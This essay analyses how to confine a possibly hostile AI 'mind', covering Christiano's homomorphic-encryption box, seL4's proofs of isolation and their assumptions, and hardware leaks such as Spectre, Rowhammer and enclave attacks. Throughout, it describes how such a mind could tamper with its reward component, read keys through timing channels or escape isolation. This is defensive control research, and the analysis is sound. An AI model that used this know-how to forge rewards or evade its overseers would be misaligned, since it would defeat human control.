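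The gain against AES was small. AES-128 encrypts its input in ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to judge the full cipher's security margin. Mythos Preview made the best attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster, mainly by removing a step in which the attacker had to try 256 values. The attack still needs the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ texts of the attacker's choice, and it does not threaten the full cipher. The model found the improvement in about a week, after first answering that there was nothing easy to find. Two researchers then spent nearly a month checking it.

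A result in November 2026 concerned two more important schemes, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which are lattice standards NIST has already adopted. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that ML-KEM protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, a large network company. An unreleased Claude model found a new way for a quantum computer to attack the mathematics behind both schemes. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of independent cryptographers, calls the scale of the attack "galactic". Even at the standards' lowest security levels, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, vastly more than known attacks require.

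Cryptographers are worried because, if designers scaled the standards up, their security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than people had believed. CIRG thinks others will probably improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will ever threaten the standards as people use them. Anthropic reported no progress with ordinary computers, and none against unstructured lattices, which lack the regularity that makes ML-KEM efficient. When Martin wrote, no human mathematician had independently checked the proofs. Software had verified them, but only AI models had compared the formal statements with the papers.

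None of these attacks is practical against a widely used system. The companies may have found others that they have not published. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes US security agencies as saying that AI companies' discoveries affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but do not pose an immediate and widespread threat. The evidence so far suggests that old, heavily studied ciphers are holding up well and newer designs less so. But this evidence comes from models that Anthropic says could not break even the most basic ciphers a year earlier, so it is weak evidence about what a much more capable mind would find.

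Even then, some kinds of cryptography would probably outlast others. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks AI has become good at this work at an ideal time, while the world is still choosing new standards. His view does not apply if AI undermines all the hard problems, or if we live in a possible world that theorists call Minicrypt, where shared-key ciphers can be secure but public-key encryption cannot. The message tag would remain secure in both cases.

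### Running a program as ciphertext

Encryption normally protects stored or transmitted data. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), Christiano proposed using it to confine a running program. His method relies on *fully homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer perform any calculation on encrypted data without decrypting it.

A toy scheme with the secret key 101 shows roughly how this is possible. The key holder encrypts a 1 by adding a small odd number to any multiple of 101, for example 707 + 7 = 714, and a 0 by adding a small even number, for example 505 + 4 = 509. To decrypt, the key holder divides by 101 and checks whether the remainder is odd or even. A computer without the key can add the two ciphertexts to get 1,223, which has the odd remainder 11 and so decrypts to 1, the sum of 1 and 0. It can also multiply them to get 363,426, which has the even remainder 28 and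 so decrypts to 0, their product. Addition and multiplication of single bits are enough to build any program that runs for a fixed number of steps.

The example also suggests why real schemes are slow. Multiplication turned remainders of 7 and 4 into 28, and the answers become wrong once a remainder passes 101. Real schemes use far larger numbers and repeatedly refresh the ciphertexts to keep this error small, which takes a lot of extra computation.

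In Christiano's proposal, the owners encrypt a dangerous AI and the information it needs, then run it without decrypting it. The AI writes an answer, which is also encrypted. The owners destroy the AI and run a small checking program, the *arbiter*, on the encrypted answer. They then decrypt a single bit that shows whether the answer passed, and use the answer only if it did. In his main example, the answer is the code of a second AI, plus whatever the arbiter needs to confirm that this AI is safe.

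He argues that the box holds because an escape through detectable physical effects would break the encryption. Suppose the AI could affect its surroundings in some detectable way, perhaps by varying the heat or radio waves that the processor gives off. Someone could then tell an encrypted run of the AI from an encrypted run of a harmless program, but the encryption is secure only if nobody can tell two encrypted programs apart. Unlike a list of known leaks, this argument also covers physical effects that nobody has thought of yet.

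This protection works only if the encryption is secure and the machine that runs the AI is "sufficiently isolated from the private key". In 2010, the first condition meant assuming that a certain lattice problem was hard. On the second, Christiano worried that computations with the key might leak it to a powerful enough AI, and suggested either doing them on a quantum computer or destroying the key and keeping only a limited means of decryption.

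The November results bear on the lattice assumption. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers* reports that Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks the efficient homomorphic schemes depend on the affected kind of lattice, while GSW, a very inefficient one, does not. A faster lattice algorithm would remove the proof of security, but it might not let the AI escape, because the AI cannot see the ciphertexts that the hardware handles and so may have no way to use the algorithm. Another proposal, *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, would avoid the assumption, but the schemes it relies on work only on quantum computers.

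The slowdown from fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) is a more immediate obstacle. The forum post *FHE can't save us* estimates that computing this way takes 1,000 to 1,000,000 times as long as ordinary computing, so an hour's work would take between six weeks and 114 years. The estimate is rough, the slowdown varies widely with the implementation, and new methods may have reduced it. An earlier version of the post, *The pragmatic side of cryptographically boxing AI*, argues that specialized chips would help less than one might hope, because most of the slowdown comes from having to perform many more operations.

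Most objections in the replies to Christiano concerned the answer that comes out of the box. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thought it very unlikely that people could verify a mind built by a hostile superintelligence yet be unable to build a safe one themselves. Christiano answered that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, and that the AI in the box would have to supply the proof. He conceded that defining safety formally might be just as hard, and said the weak point of his scheme was the test rather than the quarantine.

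Others doubted that the arbiter could withstand the AI's message. Christiano proposed making the arbiter simple enough to prove correct and giving it only a fixed-length string of bits. One commenter pointed out that people with the key might decrypt a rejected answer out of curiosity. The mathematics can't prevent that, though destroying the key might. The same commenter suggested that the AI could signal through the pattern of branches the program takes as it runs. That would work only if the hardware selected branches without encryption, and a homomorphic program can compute both branches and select one result under encryption.

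Yudkowsky's objection is weaker for narrower uses. For example, if the owners ask for the prime factors of a large number, the arbiter only has to multiply the factors and compare the product with the original number.

 

### Where the keys are

Each of these proofs assumes that the attacker sees only certain things. In the proof for the message tag, the attacker sees messages and tags but never a or b. A real computer has to store a and b in memory and run code that compares the tags. An attacker who can read that memory doesn't need to guess a or b, and one who can change the code can make it accept any tag.

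A cryptographic algorithm can be sound even when the code that runs it contains programmers' mistakes. In Anthropic's work with Mythos Preview, the model found such mistakes in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other programs use for encryption, before it attacked HAWK and AES. Christiano's box has the same difficulty, since it needs ordinary isolation to protect its private key. Cryptography can shrink what needs isolating from a whole mind to a few bytes of key and a short program, but the key and program must still be isolated.

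### The reward component's keys

Suppose the reward component tags each score it sends to its owners' records, to prevent the mind from forging one. If the component shares a kernel with the mind, the mind can look for a flaw in the kernel and read a and b. If its chance of doing this within 30 years is 5%, its chance of forging a score is also about 5%. The extra 6 in 10¹⁸ then makes no practical difference, and a longer key wouldn't help.

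The owners could move the component and its keys to a separate machine, connected to the mind's machine by a link that carries records one way and tagged scores the other. The mind would then share no kernel or processor with the keys, which would remove most of the leakage through shared hardware. It could still send a malformed record to try to trigger a bug in the code that reads it, so the owners would want a proof that this code is correct. It could also send a well-formed but false record, and the component would give it a valid tag.

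With Shamir's method, the owners can split a and b between three machines, so that each holds one share of a and one share of b. Each machine calculates the score independently, multiplies it by its share of a, and adds its share of b. Because the tag formula describes a straight line, the results are shares of the correct tag, and any two machines that calculate the same score can combine their results to produce it. No machine ever holds a or b, so the mind would have to break into two of them to forge a score. But if all three run the same software, one flaw may let it into all of them, so the owners would need to build the machines differently.

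Homomorphic encryption could also protect the component, depending on which program the owners encrypt. If they encrypt the reward function and leave it on the mind's machine, the mind can't read it but can replace it with a reward function of its own, encrypted with the public key. This would give the owners confidentiality, but they need integrity. Encrypting the mind instead would stop it from reaching the component at all, as long as the private key stayed elsewhere. But a mind that needs at least six weeks for an hour's thought would be of little use to most owners, and three small separate machines would cost them far less.

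## What does a mathematical proof of isolation guarantee?

A key is safe only if the kernel keeps other programs out of the memory that holds it. Researchers have proved that one kernel, seL4, does this under stated assumptions. seL4 is a *microkernel*, which contains only the functions that need full privileges, while file systems, network code and device drivers run as ordinary isolated programs. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts its size at 10,000 to 12,000 lines, compared with tens of millions for a mainstream operating system. He is a professor at UNSW Sydney, where the group that created seL4 now works. While working on the proof, the researchers marked each gap with the word "sorry", and they removed the last one on 29 July 2009, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*.

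### From specification to machine code

The proof starts from a *specification*, a precise statement of what the kernel must do in response to every possible request. The specification is written in a formal language so that a computer can check each step of the proof. The central theorem, *functional correctness*, is that the kernel's C code does only what the specification allows, a relationship computer scientists call *refinement*.

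Suppose a toy kernel has five pages of memory, numbered 0 to 4, and records which are free. In the specification, the record is a set, such as {1, 3, 4}. In the code, it is a single number, the sum of 2ⁿ over every free page n, so {1, 3, 4} becomes 2 + 8 + 16, or 26. When a program requests page 3, the specification removes 3 from the set and the code subtracts 8 from the number. The set is now {1, 4} and the number is 18, which still represents that set.

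If the program asks for page 3 again, the specification requires the kernel to refuse the request and leave the set unchanged. Code without a check would subtract 8 again and get 10, which stands for {1, 3}. The kernel would then list page 3 as free while a program was using it, and might give it to another program. A tester might never think to ask for the same page twice, but nobody could complete the proof until the programmer fixed this, because the proof has to show that the number and the set match after every request, from every starting point.

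Let R(a, c) mean that the machine's state c correctly represents the specification's state a. The proof shows that R holds at the start. It also shows that if R(a, c) holds and the code can go from c to c′, then the specification allows a step from a to some a′ for which R(a′, c′) holds. By induction, R holds after any number of steps, so the code never does anything that the specification forbids.

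Processors run machine code, and a faulty compiler can introduce errors when it translates a correct C program. Klein et al. (2009) had to assume in the original proof that the compiler was correct. For some versions of the kernel, separate tools now prove that the machine code has the same meaning as the C code in the main proof. Because these tools check the compiler's output, nobody has to trust the compiler itself, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code.

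### The integrity and confidentiality theorems

A kernel can perfectly implement a bad specification. If the specification let every program read all of memory, functional correctness would not protect anyone's keys. Researchers therefore also proved that the seL4 specification enforces integrity, confidentiality and availability. Functional correctness extends these results to the code.

seL4 controls access with *capabilities*. A capability is a record, kept by the kernel, that gives a program particular rights over a particular object, such as the right to read one page of memory. Suppose the mind and the reward component run as separate programs above seL4, and the mind has no capability to write to the component's memory. Let m(s) be the contents of that memory when the machine is in state s. If the mind runs an instruction or makes a request, and this takes the machine from s to s′,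 then the integrity theorem implies that

m(s′) = m(s)

The component can still change its own memory when the mind sends it a record. The theorem excludes only changes that nobody authorised.

For confidentiality, the proof compares two runs of the machine. Suppose they start in states where the component holds different keys but everything the mind can observe is the same. The proof shows that each step keeps the mind's observations the same in both runs. By induction, they stay the same for as long as the machine runs, so the mind can't work out from what it observes which keys the component holds. The one-time pad protects a message in a similar way.

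NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre that then housed the project, presented this theorem for 8,830 lines of C. The theorem applied only if devices could not access memory directly or interrupt the kernel, and if nobody could change the communication channels between programs while the system ran.

seL4 also has an unusual defence of availability. The kernel does not set aside memory for a program's requests. A program that wants the kernel to create something, such as a new thread, must supply the memory from its own allotment. The mind could use up everything it has, but it could not starve the reward component of memory by flooding the kernel with requests.

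### Why the attacker's ability does not appear

None of these theorems depends on how capable the attacker is. The equation m(s′) = m(s) holds for every state the kernel can reach and every request a program can make, including whichever request the most capable attacker would pick. Intelligence helps an attacker choose better actions, but no action available here changes m. If the proof's assumptions are true, an attack has zero chance of success.

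A proof doesn't require a list of attack methods either. In a *buffer overflow*, for example, an attacker sends more data than the program has room for and overwrites the memory next to it. Engineers have added defences against this for decades, and attackers have kept finding ways around them. A proof of functional correctness rules out all of these methods at once. If some trick let a program run its own code with the kernel's privileges, the program could write to memory it had no right to change, which the specification forbids. The proof shows that the kernel never does what the specification forbids, so no such trick exists, even one that nobody has thought of yet.

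Proving even a loose specification rules out a complete takeover. Suppose the designers prove only that the reward component's scores always lie between 0 and 100. An attacker who could run any code inside the component could make it output 500, so the proof rules out that level of control. It does not rule out a narrower bug that lets the mind change every score to 100.

Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, a page by the group that created the seL4 kernel, warns that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". The developers still run hundreds of tests on every code change, partly to check that the specification describes the kernel they wanted.

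Stating the right rules can be a large part of showing that a program is correct. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs in four ordinary programs. Each bug broke a rule the program was supposed to follow. When the model tried to argue informally that the code was correct, it found eight of the bugs if it had to work out the rules itself, and all 21 if the researchers told it the rules.

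### What the proof cost, and which machines it covers

The first proof covered 8,500 lines of C and needed 200,000 lines of proof script. Heiser puts the work at 11 person-years, not counting reusable tools. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines.

He also reports that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, which helps explain why nobody has done the same for Linux. OpenAI's agents searched about 2.8 million lines of the Linux kernel, 329 times as many as the proof covered. If a specification grows in proportion to the code, a proof for those lines would take 329², or about 108,000, times as much work, which is roughly 1.2 million person-years. By the same arithmetic, a component of 1,000 lines would take about two person-months. Both estimates are rough. Dividing the code into independent modules would reduce the work, and AI may make proofs much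 easier to write.

A proof applies only to particular versions of the kernel on particular processors, which the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists. Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the seL4 proofs, has since added the confidentiality theorem for 64-bit Arm, according to *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*. The main results are now:

| Processor | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality |
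|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No | No |

The missing theorems for x86 are a serious gap because most servers use x86 processors. The proofs also cover only a kernel running on a single processor core. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules proofs for a multi-core design for the third quarter of 2028. A newer version of the kernel can guarantee each program a share of processor time, which would help stop the mind from starving the reward component. That version has a proof of functional correctness on RISC-V, but its proof for 64-bit Arm is unfinished.

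A digital mind would probably need many cores and specialised chips, so these proofs would not cover the machine it runs on. They could cover a small separate machine for the reward component. The owners might run two programs on seL4 there, one to read the mind's records and one to hold the keys. If a malformed record let the mind take over the record reader, the kernel would still keep the mind from reaching the keys.

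Programs of this kind can be short. Heiser describes a 569-line Ethernet driver for an seL4-based system, compared with 4,775 lines for the Linux driver for the same hardware. He says early trials suggest automated tools can verify components of about this size.

### The assumptions, and who can attack them

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what has to be true for the theorems to apply to a real machine. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* adds requirements for how the owners set the system up. Together they come to nine assumptions, and a resident adversary could attack some of them much more easily than others:

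| Assumption | Could a resident adversary attack it? |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of assembly code, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct | Yes, since every system call runs some of this code |
| The hardware behaves as the formal model predicts | Yes, if ordinary instructions can make it misbehave |
| The kernel manages caches and address translation correctly | Yes, through requests that make the kernel do this work |
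| The kernel's own memory accesses behave normally, which rests on a partly informal argument | Yes, if the developers missed a necessary condition |
| Devices that access memory directly are absent or harmless | Yes, if it can control such a device |
| About 1,200 lines of boot code start the kernel correctly | Only by changing what the machine loads at its next start |
| The owners gave each program the right capabilities | It can exploit a mistake, but not create one |
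| Secrets leak only through channels in the model, which leaves out timing | Yes, though this affects only confidentiality |
| The logic is consistent and the proof checker works | No, unless it helped to write the checker or the proof |

The assumption about devices is hard to meet on a machine that runs a mind. Network cards and many specialised chips use *direct memory access* (DMA), which lets them read and write memory without going through the processor. If a driver gave such a device the wrong address, the device could overwrite the kernel, so developers have to verify these drivers too. Hardware called an *IOMMU* can limit which memory a device reaches, but none of the proofs covers the kernel's use of it.

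Boot code runs before the mind does, so the mind can't send it a hostile request. But if the mind could change the stored copy of the kernel, the machine would run an unproved kernel after the next restart. Many machines guard against this with a *root of trust*, a component that checks software before the machine runs it, but this component can have flaws too. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's AI review found a flaw in the update process of one such design, Caliptra, that could allow Caliptra to run unverified firmware.

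A mistake in the set-up can defeat the isolation. If the owners accidentally give the mind a capability to write to the component's memory, the kernel will correctly let it do so. Confidentiality holds only between *domains*, which are groups of programs that take turns on a fixed schedule, not between every pair of programs. For some configurations, developers have proved that a tool sets up the system exactly as a written description requires, but someone still has to write the right description.

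The assumption about timing is known to be false. seL4's developers say that their model leaves out timing channels, so a program might learn about a key from how long certain operations take. *Where are we with Time Protection* (Sison, 2026) treats a proof that seL4 closes these channels as future work. Until that proof exists, the confidentiality theorem rules out only key leaks through channels that the model includes.

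The proof checker is a less likely point of failure. The proof uses Isabelle/HOL, a checker whose designers kept the part that has to be correct small, and a separate program can recheck its work. These precautions are sensible because checkers can be wrong. Anthropic's tests, for example, found a flaw in Linux's eBPF verifier, which examines small programs before the kernel runs them.

### Bugs in verified systems

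So far, people have found flaws where one would expect them given these assumptions. According to the seL4 Foundation, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the proved code since 2009. Heiser cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines, which would mean 10 to 30 in 10,000 lines of ordinary code. In the same period, people found small defects in every kind of unproved code in the kernel. The Foundation has a reason to present seL4 favourably, but the code and proofs have been public since 2014, so anyone who found a counterexample could easily publish it.

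The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) reports a flaw on some 32-bit Arm machines. A program could crash the whole system by requesting cache maintenance on a page of memory that was no longer in use, because the kernel didn't check for this. The flaw affected every earlier version, including ones with a proof, because the developers had assumed that cache maintenance worked. To trigger it, an attacker needed particular capabilities that two common frameworks for building seL4 systems do not give to their components.

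Another flaw could let one program change the value that another had left in a processor register. It too affected configurations with a proof, since the proofs also assume that the code that switches between programs is correct. The worst flaw was in an x86 configuration with no proof, where a virtual machine working with the program that manages it could run its own code with the kernel's full privileges. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) had already fixed a crash, present since version 4.0.0, in the same kind of configuration.

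The best test of the cost argument would be to aim AI agents at proved code, and something close to that has now happened. The next seL4 release, 17.0.0, fixed flaws in unproved configurations and in the parts of proved configurations that the proofs leave out. The seL4 Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting a number of them and announced no flaw in the proved code. This is encouraging, but the Foundation did not say how much effort Anthropic spent or how hard it looked at the proved code.

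Other verified software has a similar record. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, which are programs that coordinate across several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. The bugs came from false assumptions behind the proofs, mostly where proved code met unproved code.

Researchers spent about six years of processor time trying to make CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof, produce wrong code from randomly generated programs. They found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested, but not in CompCert's.

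An adversary with more money, time and skill could search the parts a proof doesn't cover, such as the assembly code, the set-up and the hardware, more thoroughly than anyone has so far. In the kernel's own software, those parts amount to fewer than 2,000 lines of assembly and boot code.

### The argument from undecidability

Some people think a mathematical result rules out containment. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) begins with the *halting problem*. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop.

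Suppose a perfect harm checker could always determine whether running a given program on a given input would harm people. For any program T and input I, we could write a new program that runs T on I without affecting the outside world and then, if T stops, does something harmful. The new program would be harmful exactly when T stops on I, so the checker could be used to determine whether any program stops on any input. This is the halting problem, which no procedure can solve, so a perfect harm checker cannot exist.

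The proof is correct, but it concerns a procedure that has to work for all programs, so it doesn't rule out settling a particular case. For example, anyone can tell without a general procedure that a program will stop if all it does is print one word.

The same difficulty applies to kernels. Alfonseca and colleagues also cite Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. It follows that no procedure can decide, for every possible kernel, whether that kernel enforces isolation. The seL4 team was still able to prove isolation for its own kernel. The team needed a proof for only that kernel, wrote it with a proof in mind, and could rewrite any part they were unable to prove correct.

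A proof about a kernel doesn't require anyone to predict what the programs running on it will do. The base-and-bound check keeps a program within its memory range whether the program is harmless or harmful, and even if it never halts.

Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as a control that stops a program when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to run otherwise. Containment in this sense is impossible because it requires both. A control that refuses to run anything is easy to write and never lets a harmful program through. Useful boundaries are less extreme, but they also block many harmless actions so that nobody has to judge each one. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that any practical harm checker must make some errors. Designers can choose to have the checker err by refusing harmless programs.

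(One could also object that real computers have finite memory, which makes the halting problem solvable for them in principle. But a machine with one gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states, so this doesn't help in practice.)

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that formal verification works for restricted kinds of programs. But they argue that a superintelligence helping with problems such as epidemics and climate change could not be restricted in this way, because it would need powerful sensors and would take the state of the world as its input. This is a good argument against trying to prove that the mind itself, or all its advice, is harmless, but it is irrelevant to whether the mind can write to the reward component's memory.

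### Kernels and the physical world

Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro want to use proofs for much more than kernels. They propose building chips that run powerful AI programs only with a proof of safety, and DNA synthesis machines that work only with one. They see proof as the only reliable way to control an AI more intelligent than people.

Critics of this plan doubt that anyone can prove the things that matter most. Proofs are about symbols, and a kernel's code is made of symbols, so a proof can be about the code itself. But proving that a DNA machine will never make anything harmful to people would require a formal definition of harm, a model of how any new virus behaves in a human body, and measurements of real bodies detailed enough to start the model from. Nobody can do this today. Even with such a proof, the machine's buyer would have to confirm that the machine matched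 the one in the proof, including every chip.

Omohundro has replied that engineers need to verify only systems that they have designed for verification, and that physicists already know the laws governing everyday matter. He also expects AI to become very good at writing proofs. His point about design is a strong answer to the undecidability argument, and seL4 is an example of a system designed this way. The point helps less with biology, because nobody designed the human body to be easy to verify. Knowing the laws of physics is also not enough when the calculation would be too large to carry out.

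The two sides disagree less if one separates claims about software from claims about the world. The claim that the machine makes only sequences with a valid approval is mostly about its control software, and engineers might prove that part. Whether any approved sequence is harmful is a question of biology. In the reward example, a kernel proof can support the claim that the mind cannot change the reward function. It cannot show that the function gives high scores only to good behaviour, or that the mind will do no harm.

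The critics' objection also applies to kernels in one respect, because the proof uses only a model of the physical processor. Heiser's example is Rowhammer, in which a program accesses some memory cells so often that the contents of neighbouring cells change. If the neighbouring cells hold the reward function, m(s′) no longer equals m(s), even though every step of the proof is correct.

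## Can flaws in the hardware undermine isolation?

A program can use hardware effects to change memory, as Rowhammer does, and also to learn data it isn't allowed to read. Computer scientists worried about such leaks long before anyone proved a kernel correct.

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who gives private data to a program that someone else owns. The program needs the data to do its job, but its owner might want a copy. Lampson's term for keeping such a program from passing on the information it holds is the *confinement problem*. Wrong answers would show the customer that the program does its job badly, but a leak would usually leave no sign.

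### How information gets out

Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can read later. Less obviously, the program could hide a few bits in the amount it charges the customer. It could also signal through a file it may read but not write to, if the system stops anyone from writing to a file while another program has it open. The program opens the file to signal a 1 and closes it to signal a 0, and an accomplice reads each bit by trying to write to the file.

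The file trick uses a *storage channel*, which passes information through something the system records, in this case whether a file is open. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, describes a *timing channel* as one that conveys information by when something happens rather than by what happens. In Lampson's example, one program switches between heavy computing and heavy disk use while another measures how quickly its own work runs.

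Such signals are noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code gets information through reliably as long as the effect is not zero. Suppose each signal has a 51% chance of arriving correctly. If the sender repeats every bit 40,000 times and the receiver goes with the majority, about 3 bits in 100,000 will be wrong. At a thousand signals a second, sending a 256-bit key takes less than three hours.

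Even a slow channel is therefore unsafe. At one bit a second, it can leak a 256-bit key in 256 seconds and about 3.9 megabytes in a year. The number *a* in the reward component's tags has only 127 bits and stays the same from one score to the next. A mind that learned *a* and intercepted one tagged score could substitute any other score and work out its tag. At one bit a second, it would have all 127 bits in about two minutes. The owners could replace *a* every minute, so that less than half of it leaks before it expires, but this works only if they are right about how fast the channel is.

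Lampson knew of one rule that would certainly work, which forbids a confined program to call any other program, including the operating system, but he thought it "quite impractical". His alternative was *masking*, where the customer decides in advance what the program will put into each channel, and the operating system enforces this, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding unneeded disk accesses. Masking can use a lot of resources, so he suggested limiting a channel's capacity as a less demanding option for customers who can accept some leakage. He also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

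### Spectre

Lampson's problem concerns a program that leaks data on purpose. The reward component isn't built to leak, so a mind trying to get the reward component's keys has to find an accidental leak, or side channel. Before 2018, the known timing attacks revealed only what a program was computing, so programmers could protect a secret by being careful with the code that used it. *Spectre Attacks* (2018) showed that an attacker could read arbitrary memory from a victim's process, including data the victim was not using.

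The attacks exploit *speculative execution*. Fetching a value from main memory is slow, so a processor guesses what the program will do next and carries on. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results. Suppose a program checks that a position is inside a list before reading it. While the processor waits for the list's length, it may guess that the check will succeed and read past the end. It then discards the value, and according to the processor's manual the read has no effect. But processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a *cache*, and the discarded work can leave the cache in a state that depends on the forbidden value. Someone who measures how long later operations take can infer what the value was.

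In *Spectre is here to stay*, Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019) argue that side channels come from the techniques that make processors fast, and are not just bugs. They worked on the problem at Google, which had to protect the Chrome browser. A processor's *architecture* is the machine its manual describes, and its *microarchitecture* is the hidden hardware that implements it. Their argument relates the states of the two, much as R does in the seL4 proof, and many hidden states can represent the same visible state.

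Suppose a program receives a bit, lets it affect the cache, and then erases every visible trace. The program ends in the same visible state whether the bit was 0 or 1, but the contents of the cache differ. If that difference makes the next step faster in one case, timing that step reveals the bit. A processor can therefore always compute the right results and still leak information. Making the clock less precise doesn't prevent this, because a program can amplify the timing difference until even a coarse clock registers it.

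Their experiments confirmed this. Test programs written in C++ read memory that should have been off limits at over 1,000 bytes a second, with 99.99% accuracy. A JavaScript program with a coarse clock read over 10 bytes a second, fast enough to read a 256-bit key in about three seconds.

Software defences were slow or incomplete. Stopping speculation at every branch made a JavaScript benchmark 2.8 times slower, while narrower defences caused slowdowns of 10% to 19%. One engineer accidentally removed some of these defences while speeding up the compiler, an easy mistake because the instructions don't affect a program's results. Another variant of Spectre, in which the processor reads an old value before a pending write has replaced it, "defeats everything we could think of". Chrome's engineers gave up on separating websites within one process and put them in different processes.

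Mcilroy and colleagues tested only attacks inside a single process. They concluded that a programming language alone cannot keep one program's secrets from another when the two share memory, but they did not conclude the same about kernels.

Later Spectre attacks have also crossed from an ordinary program into the kernel. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025), which looks for hardware leaks across isolation boundaries, cites work on these attacks from 2022 and 2024. Defences have also improved. *dfence* (2026) proposes finer-grained barriers that combine hardware and software, and deals with the variant that the Chrome engineers could not handle in software alone.

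Researchers now also try to state exactly what a processor may leak. A *leakage contract* describes what running a program on a processor can reveal to an observer, so that programmers can try to prove that their secrets are not revealed. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (2026) addresses the theory, and *Granite* (2026) addresses how to prove that hardware satisfies such a contract. *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (2026) offers a way to check the software. Leakage contracts include timing in the specification, whereas the seL4 proofs left it out. But manufacturers keep most of their designs secret, so outsiders can usually only test a chip against a contract.

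The paper's title was right about the processors people have used since it was published, but it may be too pessimistic about future ones. A future processor could discard the hidden effects of a wrong guess along with its results, and keep speculative work from measurably delaying other work.

Spectre lets an attacker read memory but not write to it. For an adversary that wants to change its reward function, Spectre is only a first step. It might reveal a key, or the kernel's location, which KASLR is supposed to hide.

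### Rowhammer

Rowhammer works because main memory stores each bit as an electric charge, in cells so close together that heavy use of some can change the charge in others and so flip their bits. If the reward function gives some behaviour a weight of 4, stored as 0100, flipping the first bit changes the weight to 12.

The base-and-bound check can't prevent this. The program requests only cells it is allowed to use, so every request passes. The reference monitor has checked every access, as Anderson required, but the damage occurs in cells the program never accessed.

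Omohundro says the problem has grown worse as memory chips have become denser, and that attackers keep finding ways around new defences. He would like chips that provably behave as the digital model says they do. For the many faulty chips already in use, he suggests working out which access patterns cause bit flips and having AI rewrite programs so that they never produce those patterns. This would work better for cooperative programmers than for a resident adversary that writes its own code, unless the owners can force all of that code through the rewriting step.

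An attacker who wants to do more than crash the machine must run code on it, know its hardware and software well, find the valuable data, and keep going without interruption, perhaps for days. Most criminals have easier options. But a mind that runs on the machine for years already runs code there and has time to study the hardware and carry out the attack. Its main difficulty would be that bit flips in the wrong place tend to crash the system, and owners who investigate crashes might catch it.

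Some memory stores extra bits to correct small numbers of errors. A component with very little memory could also recheck all of it many times a second, which would be much harder for the machine that runs the mind.

### The record of processor enclaves

The processor protects an enclave from a compromised kernel or hypervisor by encrypting the enclave's memory and signing reports that show the owner which software is running, but attackers have bypassed both protections.

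*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on EPYC Milan, a family of AMD server processors. Using only software, it extracts the secret from which a processor derives the keys that sign its reports. Someone with that secret could presumably make an insecure machine look fully up to date. The paper also surveys earlier attacks on AMD's confidential virtual machines, which fail in quite different places:

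| Attack | What the attacker needs | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext side channels | Control of the hypervisor | Patterns in the encrypted memory reveal information about its contents |
| Rmpocalypse | Control of the hypervisor | The table that protects the virtual machine's memory starts out in a state the attacker chose |
| EntrySign | Full privileges on the host | The processor accepts forged updates to its own internal code |
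| Extraction of the root secret | Software only | The processor's signed reports are no longer trustworthy |
| Battering RAM | Physical access to the memory | A device redirects memory accesses while the machine runs |

AMD has since added features that hide the encrypted memory from the hypervisor and protect the performance counters, another source of leaks.

Intel's equivalent, TDX, resisted one attempted attack. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) reports that the assessors found code that looked vulnerable to Spectre and tried to use it to read the hypervisor's memory from a virtual machine. The attempt failed because the processor stops speculating at the instruction that enters the virtual machine, but the assessors needed both the experiment and Intel's confirmation to establish this. They still recommended reducing the attack surface of the software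 that manages TDX.

Attacks like Battering RAM require fitting a device to a memory slot. They matter a great deal to a cloud customer who distrusts the provider's staff. They matter less if the owners put the reward component in an enclave on the mind's machine, because the mind can't fit the device unless it controls a robot or gets a person to help.

Attacks that require control of the hypervisor also matter, even though the mind starts out as an ordinary program. The component needs an enclave mainly in case the kernel and hypervisor fail, and once they do, the mind has the privileges that most of the software attacks in the table require. OpenAI's results for Linux make such a failure fairly easy to imagine.

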